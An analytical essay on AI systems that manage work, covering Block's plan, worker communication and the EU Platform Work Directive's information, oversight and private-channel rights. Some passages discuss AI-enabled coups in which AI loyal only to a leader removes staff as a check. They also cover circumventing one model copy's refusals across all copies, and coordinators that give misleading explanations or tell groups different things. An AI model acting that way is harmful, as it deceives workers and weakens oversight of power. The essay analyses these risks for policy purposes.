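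Suppose more borrowers are falling behind on their loans. An engineer asks the system how the lending business is doing, and it replies, based on the documents she is allowed to see, that the new loan software is on schedule. A risk analyst asks the same question and is told about the late payments. Both answers are true. Whoever set the permissions knows there is a better answer than the one the engineer got, but she has no reason to suspect it.

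Whoever writes the instructions for a company-wide AI system could have more control over information than any manager had. A manager can filter what his superiors hear about one team, but his staff can sometimes report to them directly. The person writing the system's instructions could change what thousands of people hear by editing a sentence. If the system records questions, anyone who can read the record could see who has been asking about redundancies or a legal problem. Dorsey and Botha's essay does not discuss who would set the access rules or read such a record.

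The February job cuts are a useful test of Dorsey's idea that anyone at Block could have the same access to information as he does. He and his leadership team planned the cuts in under three weeks and kept the group "very, very tight". They had a fair reason for secrecy, since the news was bound to affect the share price, which rose by more than 20% in early trading. But if the plan had been in the system, Block would have had to hide it from almost everyone, including the people about to lose their jobs. Dorsey also expects to make such decisions with more confidence in future because more of the company will be "legible" to him, but that would not give employees access to his plans.

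### Fewer reasons to talk to a colleague

Managers also introduce people to each other, and colleagues get to know one another by sorting out problems that no manager has time for. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero warn that routing work through AI can fragment these ties. They propose that the AI delegate some tasks to groups instead of individuals.

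If an AI splits a job into five tasks and gives one to each of five people, none of them needs to talk to the others. The workers who said that managerial AI had displaced useful conversations described much the same problem. If the AI instead gives the whole job to the five together, each of the ten pairs has a reason to talk. They can compare what the AI has told each of them and call each other when it is wrong. Delegating to groups has been proposed as a remedy but not yet tested. It takes time, because people have to agree on who does what, and a group can talk at length and still choose badly, as some of the facilitated groups did.

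Block's plan already includes something like this remedy, since a directly responsible individual assembles a team and Buzz gives the team a shared channel. But the ties between teammates may not last. The engineers describe opening a channel for a single feature or fault and closing it when the work is done, and remote workers are unlikely to meet former teammates by chance. The record of each team's decisions remains searchable and helps the next team understand them, but it doesn't replace having a colleague to confide in.

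### Staff who know enough to object

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate. Those people learn something of the plan by taking part, and they can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems could do the same work and were loyal only to the leader, this check would disappear.

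Suppose each person who knows of a serious wrong has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If five know, it is about 10%.

Davidson and colleagues write about governments, armies and the most powerful AI projects, and nothing suggests that Block is planning anything of the kind. But companies depend on the same check on a smaller scale, and Block has been subject to it. In 2024 NBC News reported that a former employee had given federal prosecutors documents about alleged failures in the company's screening of customers and transactions. Block defended its compliance programme. An employee can hand over such documents only if her job lets her see them and understand what they mean.

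One reply is that informed staff are often a weak check. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for opening accounts that customers had not asked for, so thousands of employees knew about the practice while it continued. Some who complained internally said the bank fired them for complaining. People who fear for their jobs don't decide independently, so the 87% figure above is too optimistic.

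The AI might also refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to do this even when the orders come from the people they work for, and Davidson and colleagues recommend similar safeguards. An AI doesn't depend on a salary, so it might refuse orders that an employee would be afraid to refuse. But if every copy runs on the same model, a method that gets around one copy's refusals may work on all of them, whereas a leader who has persuaded one accountant still has to persuade the next. Refusing illegal orders also wouldn't stop legal plans that staff would have opposed.

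Dependence on informed staff can obstruct good leaders as well as bad ones. Crozier's maintenance workers were hard to overrule, but this did not make their factories better run. Dorsey's plan could also strengthen the check on leaders if it worked as he describes, because thousands of people could learn things that a few managers used to keep to themselves. But they would need to be able to ask about sensitive matters without their bosses finding out who had asked.

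Dorsey would extend the same access to Block's directors, who now rely on documents that management prepares each quarter. Directors who could question the system at any time would be much harder to mislead than Kenny's directors were, as long as the chief executive did not control what the system could tell them.

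## The European Union's Platform Work Directive

Block can largely decide what its AI tells each employee, but companies that organise work through an app in the European Union will have less choice. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives their workers a right to know how software manages them and a private way to contact one another. It also helps people whom a platform calls self-employed show that they are really employees.

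A directive sets minimum rules that each of the EU's 27 member states must write into its own law. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026, and most member states missed it.

### Who met the deadline

Only four countries were on time, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to the parliament's press release, ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. But 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes apply from January, and the directive required laws to be in force by the deadline, so Lithuania is arguably a month late too.

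Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. About ten states had finished consultations or published plans. In July, Finland's government asked for comments on a draft after a working group failed to agree on it (Valtioneuvosto, *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle*, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

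The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has turned it into law. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

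### What platforms must tell workers

Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. For monitoring, it must say what the system records, why, and who receives the data. For decisions, it must list the kinds of decision, the main factors behind them and the relative importance of those factors. It must also give its grounds for suspending an account or refusing to pay.

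Workers get a short version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also ask for a detailed version. Job applicants must hear about any system used in hiring before the selection starts. Luna told some of its applicants that it was an AI only after that point.

Workers' representatives receive the detailed version before the platform starts using a system. The platform must also consult them about introducing or substantially changing one. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

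These duties mainly address the concentration of informational power by giving people outside the company some knowledge of how the coordinator works. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. Under Article 9, riders could learn without going to court that missed shifts count against them.

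Article 9 does much less about partitioning. A platform has to explain how it assigns a task, but not what the task is for or who wants it done. A European doing the same work as the Maven labellers could find out how the platform chose her and still not know that the images were for the military.

Under Article 17, representatives can also ask for regular workers' average income and hours. An average can hide large differences, as with Uber's commission, but Article 9 lets each worker have her own data sent directly to someone else. A union could collect and compare these records, as Uber drivers did when they pooled their data.

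### A person who can overrule the system

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual automated decisions affect workers. Workers' representatives must take part. Platforms must have enough trained people with the authority to overrule the system, and may not punish them for using that authority. A human must also make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker.

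This too addresses concentrated informational power, because someone other than the coordinator has to understand a decision well enough to reverse it. But an official who reads only the coordinator's summary before approving a dismissal is relying on what the coordinator chose to include. Article 10 doesn't specify how much of the original record the official must read, and it doesn't require anyone to compare what the system told different workers, which is how an auditor would find the Saturday trick.

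Human checks can still prevent much harm. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of a decision and discuss it with a contact person with the authority to deal with it. If the platform suspends her account, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The explanation gives her some of the information the coordinator has. It can also help against a coordinator that plays groups against each other, because workers who have received written explanations can compare them.

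Article 11 excludes people whom another EU regulation classes as business users of the platform, roughly those who use it to sell their own services to consumers. Some self-employed workers may therefore have a right to general information about the system but not to an explanation under this article.

### A private line between workers

Article 20 requires platforms to let workers contact each other "privately and securely" and contact their representatives. Platforms may use their own apps for this or something equally effective, but they may not read or monitor the conversations. Article 7 bans platforms' automated systems from processing personal data about workers' private conversations.

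This channel is the directive's most direct protection from a coordinator that plays groups against each other. The day and night shifts could have used one to uncover the Saturday trick. It also helps against partitioning when the workers together hold enough of the information, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did but the Maven labellers did not.

Whether the channel is useful and legal depends largely on how the platform builds it. A message box that works only if you already know a colleague's username would do little for people who have never met. A public list of names and phone numbers would make contact easy but could break data protection law, which the channel must follow. National laws or regulators will have to settle whether, for example, workers can message everyone in their city anonymously.

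Article 7 also bans a coordinator from processing data on the emotional or psychological state of the people it talks to, and from predicting whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. A language model could easily break the first ban, perhaps without anyone intending it, by processing a courier's message that she is exhausted and desperate for money. The ban is useful because a coordinator could use such messages to identify who will accept a poor offer.

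### Marta's missing order

Suppose a platform employs 400 couriers to deliver meals. Its software gives each order to the courier with the highest score out of 100, which is made up of 50% nearness, 30% acceptance rate and 20% customer rating. On Friday, two couriers are free:

| | Nearness | Acceptance rate | Customer rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 90 | 60 | 90 | 81 |
| Jonas | 70 | 100 | 90 | 83 |

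Jonas gets the order, although Marta is nearer. If she knew the weights, she could work out that an acceptance rate of 70 would have raised her score to 84 and won her the order.

The directive may not get her that far. It requires the platform to disclose the "relative importance" of the main factors, and the platform might say only that nearness matters most, then acceptance rate, then customer rating. That ranking would also fit weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, under which Marta would have scored 82.5 and Jonas 80.5. The platform could therefore make the same honest disclosure whether Marta won the order or lost it.

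Marta could now get answers to some questions but not others:

| Marta's question | What the directive gives her |
|---|---|
| What does the software consider when it assigns orders? | The main factors and their relative importance |
| Why didn't I get Friday's order? | An explanation, unless the platform can argue that one order is too minor |
| What did it offer Jonas? | No right to know, but a private channel to ask him |
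| What did the customer pay? | Nothing specific |
| How many couriers does it expect to need tomorrow? | Nothing specific |
| Has it told couriers across the river something different? | No right to see their messages, but a channel to ask them |

If Marta went to court, a judge could order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential records, which could show what the system sent each person. But she would first need grounds for a case, and she might never have suspected that a message left something out.

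### When the software is a language model

Marta's platform uses a formula whose weights it can disclose. It could replace the formula with a language model that reads each courier's record and recent messages, then decides whom to ask and what to say. The platform could then truthfully list nearness, reliability and customer feedback as the main factors, but nobody would know how much each had mattered on Friday. The model could write Marta an explanation, but that explanation might not reflect how it actually made the decision.

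A better method would be to rerun Friday's decision with one fact changed. If the model chose Marta in 30 of 100 runs with her real acceptance rate and in 75 of 100 with Jonas's rate instead, the rate would clearly affect its choice, regardless of the explanation. The directive doesn't explicitly require tests like this, but a platform could include them in the evaluation it carries out every two years.

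It is also unclear how far the duties apply to what a coordinator chooses to tell people. Most concern decisions on matters such as pay, working time and access to work. But Article 9 requires platforms to list every kind of automated decision that affects workers "in any manner", which could include decisions about what to tell them. Even then, the platform would have to disclose only that the system makes such decisions, not what it left out of a particular message.

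### Who is outside the law

The directive covers companies that organise individuals' paid work to provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and that use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions. It applies wherever the platform is based, as long as the work takes place in the EU. Many of the information rights also cover self-employed people, but platforms have to consult only the representatives of those who count as employees.

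The directive does not cover ordinary employers that use an AI manager. The Stockholm café where Mona manages the baristas is not a platform, so the baristas get none of these rights from the directive, and the furniture maker's staff would get none either. Governments can go further than the directive requires, but Germany said in May that it had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work (DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026)).

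Some platforms hire couriers through subcontractors, so a courier may have a contract with one company and get instructions from another's software. Article 3 requires that these workers have the same protection as those the platform hires directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and support making platforms employ their couriers directly. Germany's upper house has also suggested requiring direct employment.

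National data protection authorities oversee Articles 7 to 11 where personal data is concerned, and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million under existing law for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The right to a private channel is in Article 20, which falls outside this arrangement, so each country sets its own penalty for a platform that doesn't provide a channel or secretly reads the messages sent through it.

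Spain's experience with its 2021 Riders' Law, which presumes that delivery riders are employees, is a warning that companies may evade such rules. Researchers writing in Social Europe found that one company had made superficial changes to avoid complying. A year later it had paid no penalty, although workers, unions and labour inspectors all knew about the problem.

### What platforms and unions say

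Platforms object mainly that workers could lose flexibility under the directive. Uber asked governments to protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", according to Delano. Just Eat Takeaway.com says eight in ten of its couriers in Britain and Ireland chose the job mainly for its flexibility, a figure cited in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). Businesses also worry about having to follow different rules in each country.

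Simet and Bacciarelli, who research platform work for Human Rights Watch, reply that this freedom is often limited in practice. Drivers in a dozen countries told the organisation they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Unions generally support the directive but fear governments will do too little to implement it. The Polish union Solidarność complained that the Polish government's draft mostly adopted the minimum the directive requires. Stawiska reports that unions also expect some countries to weaken existing labour laws, although the directive's terms bar countries from using it to justify reducing protection.

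The flexibility objection is about who counts as an employee. It is a weak argument against the information duties, since Marta could choose her hours just as freely if she knew how the software ranked her. A platform could more plausibly object that couriers who know the exact weights will game them, for example by accepting orders to raise their scores and then delivering late. That might justify giving approximate weights, but it does not justify stopping couriers from talking to one another. The public debate may be overlooking the difference between employment status and information duties. *A window of opportunity at risk* finds that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to legal classification.

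### Laws for other workplaces

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary employers. It classes some workplace AI as high-risk, including systems that monitor and evaluate workers or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Employers must notify affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. This requirement could cover an AI like Mona, but employers only have to say that workers will be subject to the system, not give the factors listed in Article 9 of the Directive. The Act also provides no channel for workers to communicate with each other.

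The AI Act's rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment published that July delayed them until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and also delayed the duty to inform workers.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general, with rights to information and human oversight similar to those of platform workers. The Parliament can't propose such a law itself, and its request doesn't bind employers. Wider rules would close the gap between Marta and the Stockholm baristas, but if they copied only the information rights and not Article 20, they would do little to help workers find out that a manager had told them different things.

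In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 generally bars employers from forbidding or punishing conversations about pay among most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union. Andon Labs employs Luna's staff, so they should be able to compare wages. But the Act excludes independent contractors, which is how Uber classifies its American drivers, and it doesn't require an employer to give workers who never meet a way to talk. A coordinator could keep 100 remote employees apart by never introducing them, without breaking any rule against banning pay talk.
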